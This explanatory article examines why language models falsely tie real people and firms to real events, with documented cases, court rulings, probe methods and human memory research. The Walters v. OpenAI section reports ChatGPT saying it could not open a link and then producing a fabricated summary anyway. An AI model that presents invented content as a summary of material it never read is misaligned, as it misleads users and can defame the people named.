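# Why language models link real people and organisations to real events they had no part in

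## What a false pairing is and how a model comes to state one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One kind links a real event to a real person or organisation that had no part in it. In a hypothetical case, a regulator fines accounting firm B for approving the books of a company that later collapsed in a fraud. When a user asks a chatbot about another accounting firm, A, the chatbot replies that the regulator fined A over the collapse.

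A *false pairing* is a statement that links a real person or organisation, the *actor*, to a real event in which the actor had no part, or a different part from the one stated. Because both the actor and the event must be real, the definition excludes much of what people usually call hallucination, such as invented books or crimes.

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, reproduced the answer in the complaint it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. In the answer, two boys aged 7 and 10 had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen was the father who had murdered them, tried to murder his third son and been sentenced to 21 years. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, with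 an age gap close to the one in the answer.

Here the man is real but the murders, on noyb's account, are not. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines an "entity" error as one where changing a single name can make the whole sentence correct, and an "invented" error as one built on something that does not exist. The sentence about the fine becomes true if B replaces A, but no change of name would make the story of the pond true. Checking the two also gives different results, because a reader who looks up the accounting scandal will find real news coverage of it and may take that as support for the false statement.

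In the complaint, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggests a fine. The Irish Data Protection Commission has led the case since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending a year and eight months after filing.

### Three kinds and two routes

False pairings come in three kinds, which differ in what connects the actor to the event or to its true owner.

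- In a *role swap*, someone connected with an event in one role (reporter, witness, illustrator) receives another, usually that of culprit. Microsoft's Copilot did this to the German court reporter Martin Bernklau.
- In a *namesake merger*, the model treats two actors with the same or a similar name as one.
- In a *peer swap*, an actor receives an event that belongs to another of the same kind, as firm A received firm B's fine.

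Each of these kinds can arise in two ways. The model may answer from its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which hold whatever it can recall without looking anything up. Or it may misread its *context*, the text it is given when it answers. The context includes the question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents the chatbot's software has fetched and added, for example by web search (this is called *retrieval*). The invented examples below show each kind arising in each way.

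| | From the weights | From misreading the context |
|---|---|---|
| Role swap | With no documents to hand, the model answers that a crime reporter committed the robberies she covered | A search returns her articles, and the answer takes the name in the byline for the defendant's |
| Namesake merger | A dentist receives the bribery conviction of a mayor with the same name | A search returns pages on both, and the answer fuses them into one life |
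| Peer swap | Firm A receives firm B's fine | An article mentions both firms, and the answer attaches the fine to the wrong one |

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a real example of a model merging people from retrieved text. Their software took a name shared by several people on Wikipedia, retrieved the five passages that best matched a request for a biography, and placed them in the model's context with an instruction to use nothing else. For the name Dick Hanley, Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a single biography of a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports each statement in the biography individually, but no such man existed. A fact-checker who tests each sentence separately, without checking which Hanley it concerns, will find no errors.

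The two routes resemble the standard distinction in hallucination research between factuality and faithfulness, but they are not the same. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes factuality as consistency with knowledge about the world and source faithfulness as support from the supplied or retrieved text. These terms differ in what a checker compares the answer with, while the routes differ in where the error came from. If a retrieved web page itself blames firm A for the scandal and the model repeats it, the answer is faithful to its source but false about the world. The error came from the page, since the model read it correctly.

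Other cases fit more than one category. If A and B have similar names and work in the same trade, one mix-up can be both a peer swap and a namesake merger. The routes can also combine. For example, a retrieved article may leave it unclear who did what, and associations in the weights may then lead the model to the wrong name. An outside observer often cannot tell which route produced the error.

Holmen's case is less clear-cut than the contrast above suggests. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with his name. A criminal namesake is therefore unlikely, but the model may still have taken details from another family's tragedy, which would bring the answer closer to a false pairing. It is also unclear how the model arrived at the answer. Holmen had entered his brother's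 name into the chatbot the same day, and noyb conceded, in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that his earlier searches could have influenced the answer. Noyb published a screenshot of the answer but not the whole conversation, and The Decoder could not reproduce the claims with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

### How a model answers a question about a person

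In the strict sense, as Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London puts it in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a large language model is a function. A sequence of tokens goes in, and a probability for every possible next token comes out. A *token* is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; an unusual surname may take several. The chatbot is a larger system around this function. It picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

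P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". No factor in this product stands for the truth of the finished sentence.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which come from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable, and it repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The weights normally stay fixed while the model answers, so they are the same for every user, but the context changes with every conversation.

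OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the text they learn from. This claim concerns the form of storage, since the weights are numbers rather than a file of sentences. The weights can still make a model likely to reproduce a passage, and the same OpenAI page lists removing duplicates as a way to reduce the risk of repeating training data.

To get from a question to the next token, nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains it step by step. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and each layer changes the lists by adding to the numbers in them. A token's list at a given layer is called its *hidden state*.

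Each layer has two main parts. The *attention* block moves information between positions in the text. For every position it computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, with weights that sum to 1, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions to the hidden state. This is how the hidden state at the end of a long question can come to reflect a name near its beginning, and how the pieces of a surname can combine. The *feed-forward* block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its units responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, in proportion to the response, adds its own fixed list of numbers. In compact form, leaving out some rescaling:

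state after attention = old state + attention output

new state = state after attention + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The regulator fined the accounting firm", and the firm it fined was B. Each firm's name is one token, and the scores are 2.0 for B, 1.5 for A and −1.0 for a third firm, with everything else negligible. The softmax gives B 60%, A 37% and the third firm 3%. If the chatbot picks a token at random with these probabilities, it will name the wrong firm in about two answers out of five, even though B has the highest score. The same question can therefore produce a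 false pairing one time and a correct answer the next, with no change in the weights.

Once the chatbot has sampled the name A, that name becomes part of the context, and every later token has to fit it. The rest of the answer may describe A's failings in the audit in detail and in the neutral tone of business news.

### Why fluency needs no record of who did what

A conventional database of regulatory fines would have a row for each firm, and a query about firm A would return that row, or nothing if there wasn't one. A language model has no such rows to look up. Whatever the question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "I don't know" is one of many possible continuations. The model declines to answer only when that continuation becomes more probable than the alternatives.

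Most of a sentence about a scandal does not depend on who was involved. Reports of audit failures share a vocabulary and an order of events: the collapse, the inquiry, the fine, the statement of regret. A model that has learned this pattern from thousands of reports can write a convincing new one about any firm. Only the choice of name requires the association between B and this scandal. If the weights hold that association weakly or not at all, the model can still write a fluent sentence naming A, because A is also an accounting firm. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen fits this pattern. It described a case that "shocked the local community and the nation" and a prison sentence said to be Norway's maximum, details one would expect in a report of almost any Norwegian child murder.

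Shanahan argued in an earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to follow them in the vast body of human-written text. The reply "Neil Armstrong" is true because so much of that text is correct on this point. Shanahan later objected to readers who thought he was dismissing models as *just* predictors. His objection is relevant here because good prediction requires many correct associations between people and events, and the weights do contain them. But a model can write an equally polished sentence whether or not it has the relevant association.

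### Probes and AUROC

Anyone with access to the network can look for signs of an error in its hidden states as well as in its printed answer. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as truth, from hidden states. To build one, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

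With a hidden state of only three numbers (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) and coefficients (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), the weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 2.1, which the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻²·¹), converts to a score of 0.89. If the researcher fitted the coefficients so that false statements score high, this statement looks false. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, enough for a probe to fit its training examples by accident, so the researcher has to test it on statements that were not used in the fitting. Even if the probe passes, this shows only that the property can be read from the hidden state, and the model may not use it when producing its own answer.

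Researchers often compare probes and other detectors by their *AUROC*, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Google's *ROC and AUC* uses spam filters to explain it as the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In error detection, this is the chance that a random error scores higher than a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

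Suppose a probe scores seven answers. The three false ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four correct ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error at 0.9 outscores all four correct answers. The errors at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore three and lose to the correct answer at 0.7. The probe wins ten pairs of twelve, an AUROC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

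The AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, but a working detector needs one. With an alarm at 0.5, this probe catches two of the three errors and wrongly flags one of the four correct answers. The AUROC also does not depend on how common errors are, although their frequency matters a great deal in use. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers of which 10 were false, the probe would catch about 7 of the errors and raise about 248 false alarms, but its AUROC would still be 0.83.

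## Documented cases and what they reveal

People whom chatbots have falsely accused usually have a screenshot, but they don't have access to the model's hidden states, which a probe requires. Their cases show what the model wrote and who really did what. How the error arose can only be inferred, and the inference is stronger in some cases than in others.

### A newspaper designer and the Grimmer case

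Cheryl Grimmer was three when she disappeared from a beach in New South Wales in 1970. A teenager confessed the following year. Decades later prosecutors charged him, then dropped the case in 2019 after a judge ruled the confession inadmissible. In October 2025 a member of the state parliament named him under parliamentary privilege, which protects speech in parliament from legal action. His name remained legally suppressed outside the chamber.

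The *Sydney Morning Herald* illustrated its coverage of the case with work by one of its designers and credited the designer by name, as newspapers usually do. Google's AI Mode, a section of Google Search in which a language model writes the answer, then identified the designer as the confessed killer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) attributes the error to the system picking up the illustrator's name along with the victim's. Google corrected it quickly.

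The model swapped roles and presented an illustrator as the culprit, much as people sometimes mistake a bystander for the offender. It probably got the name from text in its context. The illustrator drew the picture in 2025 for a new story, so a model trained earlier could not have learned the credit from that page.

The problem with this explanation is that none of the eight sources cited in the answer named the designer or the suspect. The software may have fetched the *Herald*'s page without listing it, or the credit line may have reached the model in another form, such as a search snippet. In either case, the citations were not a full record of the text the model had received.

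The suspect's name was suppressed, so anyone who asked who had confessed was asking for a name that news pages could not lawfully print. A correct answer would have explained that, but the model supplied a name. The suppression also removed the easiest way to catch the error, because a reader who opened all eight links would have found the disappearance and the confession confirmed, but no other man's name to contradict the answer.

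### Bard's case studies for an Australian inquiry

In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics used Bard, then Google's chatbot, to help with submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into the consulting industry. The submissions argued for tighter regulation and included case studies of misconduct by large accounting firms. Parliament published them under privilege. Consultancy.com.au's *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023) compares the claims with the facts.

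| Claim in the submissions | What was true | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG was complicit in wage theft at the 7-Eleven shops, and several partners resigned | KPMG's only work for 7-Eleven was a data integration project, and no partner lost a job over the scandal | False pairing of no clear kind, with invented resignations |
| KPMG audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal | KPMG has never been the bank's auditor | Peer swap |
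| The liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed builder, sued Deloitte over failed audits | Deloitte was Probuild's administrator | Role swap, with an invented lawsuit |
| Deloitte falsified the accounts of Patisserie Valerie, a British cake chain | Grant Thornton was the auditor | Peer swap, with a graver accusation added |

Underpaid workers at 7-Eleven, bad financial advice at the Commonwealth Bank and false accounts at Patisserie Valerie are all matters of public record. Only the claims that KPMG or Deloitte played a part in them were false. It is therefore too broad to call the claims "invented", as the headline does, or the events imaginary, as the article does.

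The 7-Eleven claim does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. KPMG had worked for the company on a data project, but that did not give it a role in the underpayment of shop staff, and KPMG did not obviously take the place of a rival firm. A fifth claim is even harder to classify. According to the submissions, Deloitte had advised National Australia Bank on a scheme to defraud its customers. Consultancy.com.au reports that this never happened. If the scheme itself was fictitious, the claim is an invention, like the murders in the Holmen case, rather than a false pairing.

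Probuild is the most instructive of the four cases. An auditor checks a company's accounts, an administrator takes control if the company is failing, and large accounting firms do both jobs. Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, so its name belongs in news reports of the collapse. A model that had learned only that the two names go together could give Deloitte either role, and lawsuits against auditors are a familiar part of stories about bankrupt companies.

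The Patisserie Valerie error needs a different explanation, since Deloitte was not the company's auditor. The wording of the question may largely explain it. If a user asks for scandals involving Deloitte, the firm is already named and the model has to supply only the scandal. Grant Thornton cannot be the answer, however strongly the model associates it with the cake chain. In the Grimmer case, the crime was given and the model had to supply the name.

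Nobody outside Google can tell whether Bard fetched any web pages for these answers, so how the errors arose is uncertain. They involved several unrelated companies in two countries, which fits weak recall better than the misreading of a single article. But a search that returned several pages about accounting scandals could have produced the same mixture.

Andrew Yates, the head of KPMG in Australia, objected that the academics had relied on AI "without comprehensive fact-checking". Deloitte was milder and asked for a correction. The academics apologised unreservedly to the firms. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists two submissions from the group, along with superseded versions and replies from the firms. All of the Big Four (Deloitte, KPMG, EY and PwC) replied to one of the submissions.

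### Seven more cases

The table below lists further cases in which a language model linked a person or firm to someone else's event, or gave them the wrong role in an event. Statements from a plaintiff's court filing are marked as alleged.

| Who | Product | True role | Stated role | Kind | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | ChatGPT | Whistleblower in a bribery scandal | Participant in the bribery | Role swap | Weights |
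| Martin Bernklau, German journalist | Microsoft Copilot | Court reporter | Confessed child abuser | Role swap | Context, perhaps helped by weights |
| James Keene, American author | Google's AI search | Prisoner who drew admissions from a murder suspect | Convicted murderer (alleged) | Role swap | Context |
| Jeffery Battle, American aerospace educator | Microsoft Bing | None | Man convicted of seditious conspiracy (alleged) | Namesake merger | Context |
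| Ashley MacIsaac, Canadian fiddler | Google AI Overview | None | Convicted sex offender (alleged) | Namesake merger | Context |
| Two Munich publishers | Google AI Overview | None | Associates of firms suspected of subscription scams | Peer swap | Context, steered by the query |
| A German doctor | Google AI Mode | None | Professor suspended and convicted | Peer swap | Context, steered by the query |

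Hood's case is the clearest example of an error from the weights. The New Daily (2024) reports that ChatGPT falsely named him as taking part in a bribery scandal involving the Reserve Bank of Australia. Hood had worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of the bank and had told the authorities about the bribes. The answers came to light in early 2023, when ChatGPT ordinarily answered without searching the web, so the error came from the weights unless something in the users' questions prompted it. News reports about the scandal often mention Hood, so the model could easily have learned to associate his name with it. But it did not reliably reproduce the fact that he had reported the bribery rather than taken part in it. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but abandoned the case.

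*AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* (Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, 2024) reports that when Bernklau typed his own name into Copilot, it described him as a 54-year-old child molester who had confessed. He had spent years reporting on criminal trials. Copilot draws on web search, and a search for a court reporter's name returns mostly articles he wrote about other people's crimes. An age and a confession are the sort of detail such articles give about a defendant. The same articles may also have been in the training data, in which case the model's weights would already have linked Bernklau to the crimes before Copilot searched the web. An outsider cannot separate the two influences.

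Keene's case is similar, except that his connection to the crimes is well known. While in prison for drug offences, he befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, as part of a deal with the authorities. He wrote a memoir about it, which later became a television series. His lawsuit alleges that Google's AI answers presented him as a convicted murderer. Almost any page about Keene also describes murders, so an accurate summary must attribute each statement to the right man.

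### Two people with one name

Battle is an aerospace educator and US Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently, pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy after trying to join the Taliban. According to the educator's complaint against Microsoft, Bing combined the two men in one summary, which described the educator's business career and then the other man's prison sentence. As in the biography of Dick Hanley, much of the summary was accurate about one man or the other. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024 without ruling on whether the summary was defamatory.

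The consequences for MacIsaac were more immediate. He learned of the error in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, which was to host one of his concerts, confronted him with it and cancelled. According to Search Engine Journal, his statement of claim alleges that a Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, gave him convictions for luring a child online, for sexual assault and for an assault that injured someone, and placed him on Canada's register of sex offenders. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, which has not yet tested his claims.

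Briefly's *Musician Cancelled as AI Falsely Accuses Him of Horrific Crimes* attributes the error to a blend of the musician's biography with that of another person of the same name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316* more cautiously describes the cause as apparent mistaken identity. Google's system probably merged pages it had retrieved, but this is inferred from the match between the false statements and another man's record. Neither account reproduces those pages, and Google has since changed the summary.

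### When the query supplies the accusation

The Munich case and the German doctor's case are better documented, because courts examined the answers and lawyers have since gone through the decisions. In both, unlike in the name-only searches, the person searching had already typed a word for wrongdoing or trouble at work.

The first Munich plaintiff owns twelve publishing brands, and the second, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026 someone searched for the publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". UTS notes that Google's autocomplete suggested adding a word of this kind. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the two answers that followed, six days apart. Both began with "Yes", associated the publishers with other companies suspected of running subscription traps,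 described typical features of the fraud and gave advice to victims.

None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The first source cited in both answers was a law firm's article about another company, and it did not mention the publishers. The Association of German Publishers and Booksellers supplied an affidavit stating that no connection existed, and Google offered no substantiated argument against it.

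This is strong evidence about the role of the context, much stronger than in the other cases. The cited article described one company's suspected practices, and the answer attributed them to another. This does not prove that the context alone was responsible, because the court examined the links that Google displayed, not everything its software had fetched. Some customers were dissatisfied, but the court found that the reviews Google pointed to concerned service and the handling of orders, not subscriptions that people had taken out unwittingly. A model with a question about a scam, an article about a scam and some angry reviews had the material for a plausible answer, but no page that linked the scam to the publishers.

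The doctor was a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August a colleague drew his attention to a search for his name with the word *Freistellung*, meaning release from duties or suspension. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that AI Mode said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment cases, all of which concerned another former professor. The German law firm Löffel Abrar adds in *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* that the criminal case was for sexual coercion.

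The mix-up was probably a peer swap. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, notes that both men had been university professors and had left a post. Forrester, who advises companies on search, suggests that the software retrieves pages that match on a name or on attributes such as job, institution and city, and that the model then combines them into one story. The doctor's public record did not explain why he had left, and Forrester offers the opinion that this gap made the model more likely to use the other man's story. The explanation is plausible, and the gap resembles the missing name in the Grimmer case, but it is an outsider's reconstruction.

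### Errors that came back

Both German plaintiffs complained to Google, then found much the same statements again. The publishers' lawyer emailed a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the publishers used. On 10 February a new search still produced a similar summary. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing, Google argued that a revision of its system had removed the texts, but the court held that a recurrence "cannot be reliably ruled out".

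The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the answer. Google told him it would take no action, and a formal warning from his lawyer on 15 September also failed. Another search with additional terms brought up similar texts. His application to the court eventually covered three versions.

Both cases show why removing a particular wording may not be enough. The system writes a new answer for each search, so if the same pages come up and the model again attaches them to the wrong person, it can repeat the accusation in different words. Neither case involved an error returning after a successful correction, however. In Munich the text remained after a complaint, and in the doctor's case Google had refused to correct anything. Google quickly corrected the error in the Grimmer case and changed the MacIsaac summary, but a differently worded search might still have brought those errors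 back.

### A mixed case: Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American lawsuit over such an answer is not purely about a false link between a real person and a real event. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He first pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document.

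ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary anyway. According to the summary, the Foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, for embezzling money as the group's treasurer. Walters is a real person and the lawsuit was real, but he was not a party to it and had never been the group's treasurer, and the case had nothing to do with embezzlement.

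The answer linked a real man to a real lawsuit and also gave a false account of what the lawsuit was about. Mishra and colleagues' test distinguishes this error from the one about Patisserie Valerie. Changing the firm's name would largely correct that error, but replacing Walters's name with another would not make this summary true. The choice of Walters was probably not arbitrary, since he is a prominent commentator on gun rights, the field in which the Foundation works.

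The error also arose in an unusual way. ChatGPT had a web address, some earlier passages and an instruction to summarise. The linked complaint never entered its context, so ChatGPT could not have misread it. The model's weights supplied a familiar kind of lawsuit and a name to go with it. Riehl had seen the real complaint, soon established that the summary was wrong and did not publish it.

### What the courts have decided

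In May 2025 a court in Georgia gave summary judgment for OpenAI, which ended Walters's suit without a trial. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. Because that reasoning depends heavily on one reader's scepticism, it would be harder to apply to MacIsaac, who says a concert host believed what it read.

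Two American plaintiffs did better in 2026, at an earlier stage of litigation, when courts allowed Keene and Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to proceed with their suits against Google. The OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) summarises Starbuck's allegations that Google's AI systems falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to white supremacy. These decisions mean only that the claims could succeed if proved. They do not settle whether Google's systems produced the statements or whether Google is liable for them.

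German courts have gone further against Google. On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction the two publishers had requested, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law had previously treated a search engine as an indirect participant in any wrong done by the pages it lists, liable only once someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement, because Google's system had composed it and it contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.

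Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The Georgia court took the opposite approach, although the products and readers in the two cases also differed. The publishers did not win on everything, as they failed to prove that a statement about a debt collection agency was untrue, and another statement they complained of did not appear in either overview.

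Google announced an appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". Forrester, relying on later reporting by The Decoder, writes that Google settled before any higher court considered the ruling.

By then a second German court, the Regional Court of Aachen, had followed the Munich reasoning. It ruled for the doctor on 24 September 2026, less than four weeks after he had first heard of the answer. It issued the order on an emergency basis without hearing Google, which can still challenge it. The judges knew from their own court's work that the criminal case had been against somebody else. They held Google responsible for answers that its system composes, and also relied on the doctor having told Google twice.

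A Berlin court had taken a different view in early June, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability. But that dispute was about trade marks. A perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations, and Forrester notes that the overviews had accurately repeated what other sites said. The Berlin and Munich courts described the product in incompatible terms, but no court has yet had to choose between those descriptions on the same facts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider a related question, since Vetrugno reports that a higher court in Hamm allowed an appeal to it in an unfair-competition case.

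### What case reports cannot show

These cases don't show how often models make such errors. Google told Deutsche Welle's Richard Connor that the "vast majority" of its AI Overviews provide accurate information. That could be true even if every case above happened exactly as described, because a very small share of a very large number of searches is still a lot of errors. Estimating the share would require choosing questions in advance, putting them to the model and counting both the right and wrong answers. Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database instead collect errors that somebody noticed and reported.

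Those errors are not a fair sample either. Nearly all the cases here concern crime or fraud, but that does not show that models are particularly prone to false accusations. A man whom a chatbot wrongly credits with a rival's prize has little reason to hire a lawyer, and he may never hear of the error. Journalists, musicians and companies are also more likely than most people to discover what a search engine writes about them, whereas the doctor found out only because a colleague happened to tell him.

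A complaint does not prove that an answer was false. PPC Land describes an earlier case in Frankfurt, Germany, in which a surgeon sued over an AI Overview. The court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect summary, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. Several of the American and Canadian cases have not reached the stage where a court would examine whether the answer was false.

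A screenshot also records only one answer. It does not show the probabilities from which the model drew that answer, so an error that appears once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one that appears every time. Pfitzer advises people to save the search terms, date and time, because AI answers change from one query to the next. Even a careful record leaves out the model's hidden states, so it cannot show whether the model had the correct association and failed to use it.

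The Aachen court held that Google could easily have checked the doctor's complaint, because its own AI would have concluded that the statements were false if given his objections. This is a sensible argument about what Google could reasonably have done, but it is weak evidence about what information the model had when it wrote the first answer. The objections would have become part of the context and might have supplied the correct information, or simply prompted the model to agree.

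Outsiders often cannot tell whether a false statement came from a model's weights or from web pages it was given. For an early chatbot without web access, as in Hood's case, there is a good argument for the weights. For a search product, finding out would require repeating the question with the pages that the software placed in the context removed or altered. If the false statement persisted without them, the weights would be the most likely source, and if it disappeared, the pages would be. Google and Microsoft could run that test on their own systems, but the people named in the answers cannot, because they see only the finished text and whatever links the company chose to display.

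## Human memory experiments on who did what

Witnesses also blame real crimes on people who had nothing to do with them. In a well-known case, described in the learning site 1Cademy's *Example of Misattribution*, a rape victim identified Donald Thomson, an Australian expert on eyewitness testimony, in a police line-up. During the attack, Thomson was appearing on a live television programme with an assistant police commissioner to talk about how unreliable eyewitnesses are. The victim had been watching the programme when her attacker struck. She remembered Thomson's face correctly but not where she had seen it.

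The story comes from textbooks, and a single case can't show how common such errors are or what causes them. Psychologists have therefore staged events in which they know who did what and can change one condition at a time.

### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the most widely used account of these errors. It starts from the idea that a memory carries no label recording its source, so people have to judge whether they saw, heard about, read or imagined what they remember. This judgement is called source monitoring. An encyclopedia article of the same name gives the example of a witness who has to decide whether she saw the defendant holding a knife or only learned of the knife afterwards.

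People base this judgement mostly on the memory itself. Memories of things a person has seen usually contain more perceptual detail, such as colour and position, and more context, such as time and place, than memories of things she has only imagined. Memories of imagined things contain more trace of the effort of imagining them. General knowledge also helps. A man who remembers his grandmother at last year's wedding, though she had died five years before it, can conclude that he dreamt it or is thinking of another wedding.

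People usually make the judgement quickly and without noticing. The image of the knife is vivid, so it feels like something they saw. They can also check more slowly, trying to recall where they were standing, which hand held the knife and whether the newspapers mentioned one. This slower check takes time and attention, and people often skip it if they are distracted or the first answer seems good enough.

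If people judge a source by comparing the memory with what each possible source would have left behind, they should make more errors when the sources are alike. Two men of similar build in the same shop should be easier to confuse than a man in a shop and a woman on the radio. Errors should also increase when the memory has little detail, for instance because the witness was distracted or a long time has passed. And someone who skips the slow check should make errors even when her memory contains the information she needs. Prompting her to check should then reduce the errors, which it could not do if she had forgotten that information.

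People who watch someone else perform an action sometimes remember later that they did it themselves. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, tested whether confusion between similar sources could explain this error. In two online experiments, the confusion was symmetrical: people also remembered their own actions as the other person's. One would expect this if they were mixing up two similar sources, rather than showing a special tendency to appropriate other people's actions.

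### Names that became famous overnight

In 1989 Larry Jacoby, Colleen Kelley, Judith Brown and Jennifer Jasechko showed that people can mistake the familiarity of a name for fame. According to Literary Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity*, college students read a list of distinctive names of people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They then saw a longer list that mixed some of these names with the names of celebrities, such as the runner Roger Bannister, and judged whether each person was famous. Students who judged the names straight away knew that Weisdorf was not famous. Students who waited 24 hours were more likely to say he was.

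The design sets recollection against familiarity. Students who recollect reading "Weisdorf" on the first list can be sure that he is not famous, while those who only find the name familiar have a reason to think that he is. Recollection fades faster than familiarity, so a day later the name still seems familiar but fewer students remember why.

A day's delay may change other things too, but Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, also produced the effect by having some people read the names while doing a second task. These people were much worse at recognising the names later, but the names had gained just as much familiarity, as measured by judgements of fame. Distracting people during the fame test also made it harder for them to use their memory of the list. This supports the idea that names can feel familiar without the attention needed for a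 slow check.

Macmillan's *False Fame*, a textbook page, connects the result with the "sleeper effect" in research on persuasion, where people at first reject information from a doubtful source but are influenced by it later. In both cases people remember the information longer than they remember the reason to discount it. False fame is a vaguer error than naming the wrong culprit, though, because participants don't have to say what Weisdorf did.

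### Asking people for the source

If people often have the information they need but do not use it, asking a different question might prevent errors. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested this in 1989. They showed people a picture and then had them read a description of it that mentioned objects that were not there. Some people were asked only whether they had seen each object, and they often said yes to objects that only the text had mentioned. Others were asked whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and the effect of the misleading text disappeared in this group.

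The two groups had seen the same picture and read the same text, so their memories should have been equally good. People can answer yes to a yes-or-no question simply because they recognise the object, but to answer a question about its source they have to consider where they came across it. The list of options may also have helped by reminding people that the text was a possible source and might have mentioned things the picture did not show.

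Another theory is that misleading information overwrites the original memory. In a second experiment published the same year, Lindsay and Johnson had people read the misleading description before they saw the picture rather than after. People still reported having seen objects from the text. The text could not have overwritten a memory that did not yet exist, so at least this error must have another cause, and confusion about sources is an obvious candidate.

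Asking people for the source of a memory does not always get the right answer. In other experiments on suggestion, people who tried to name the source were sometimes wrong. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, points out that Lindsay and Johnson presented the misleading text immediately after the event, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. By then a witness may have lost the details she would need to identify the source, and asking her about it cannot restore them.

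### The Deese-Roediger-McDermott word lists

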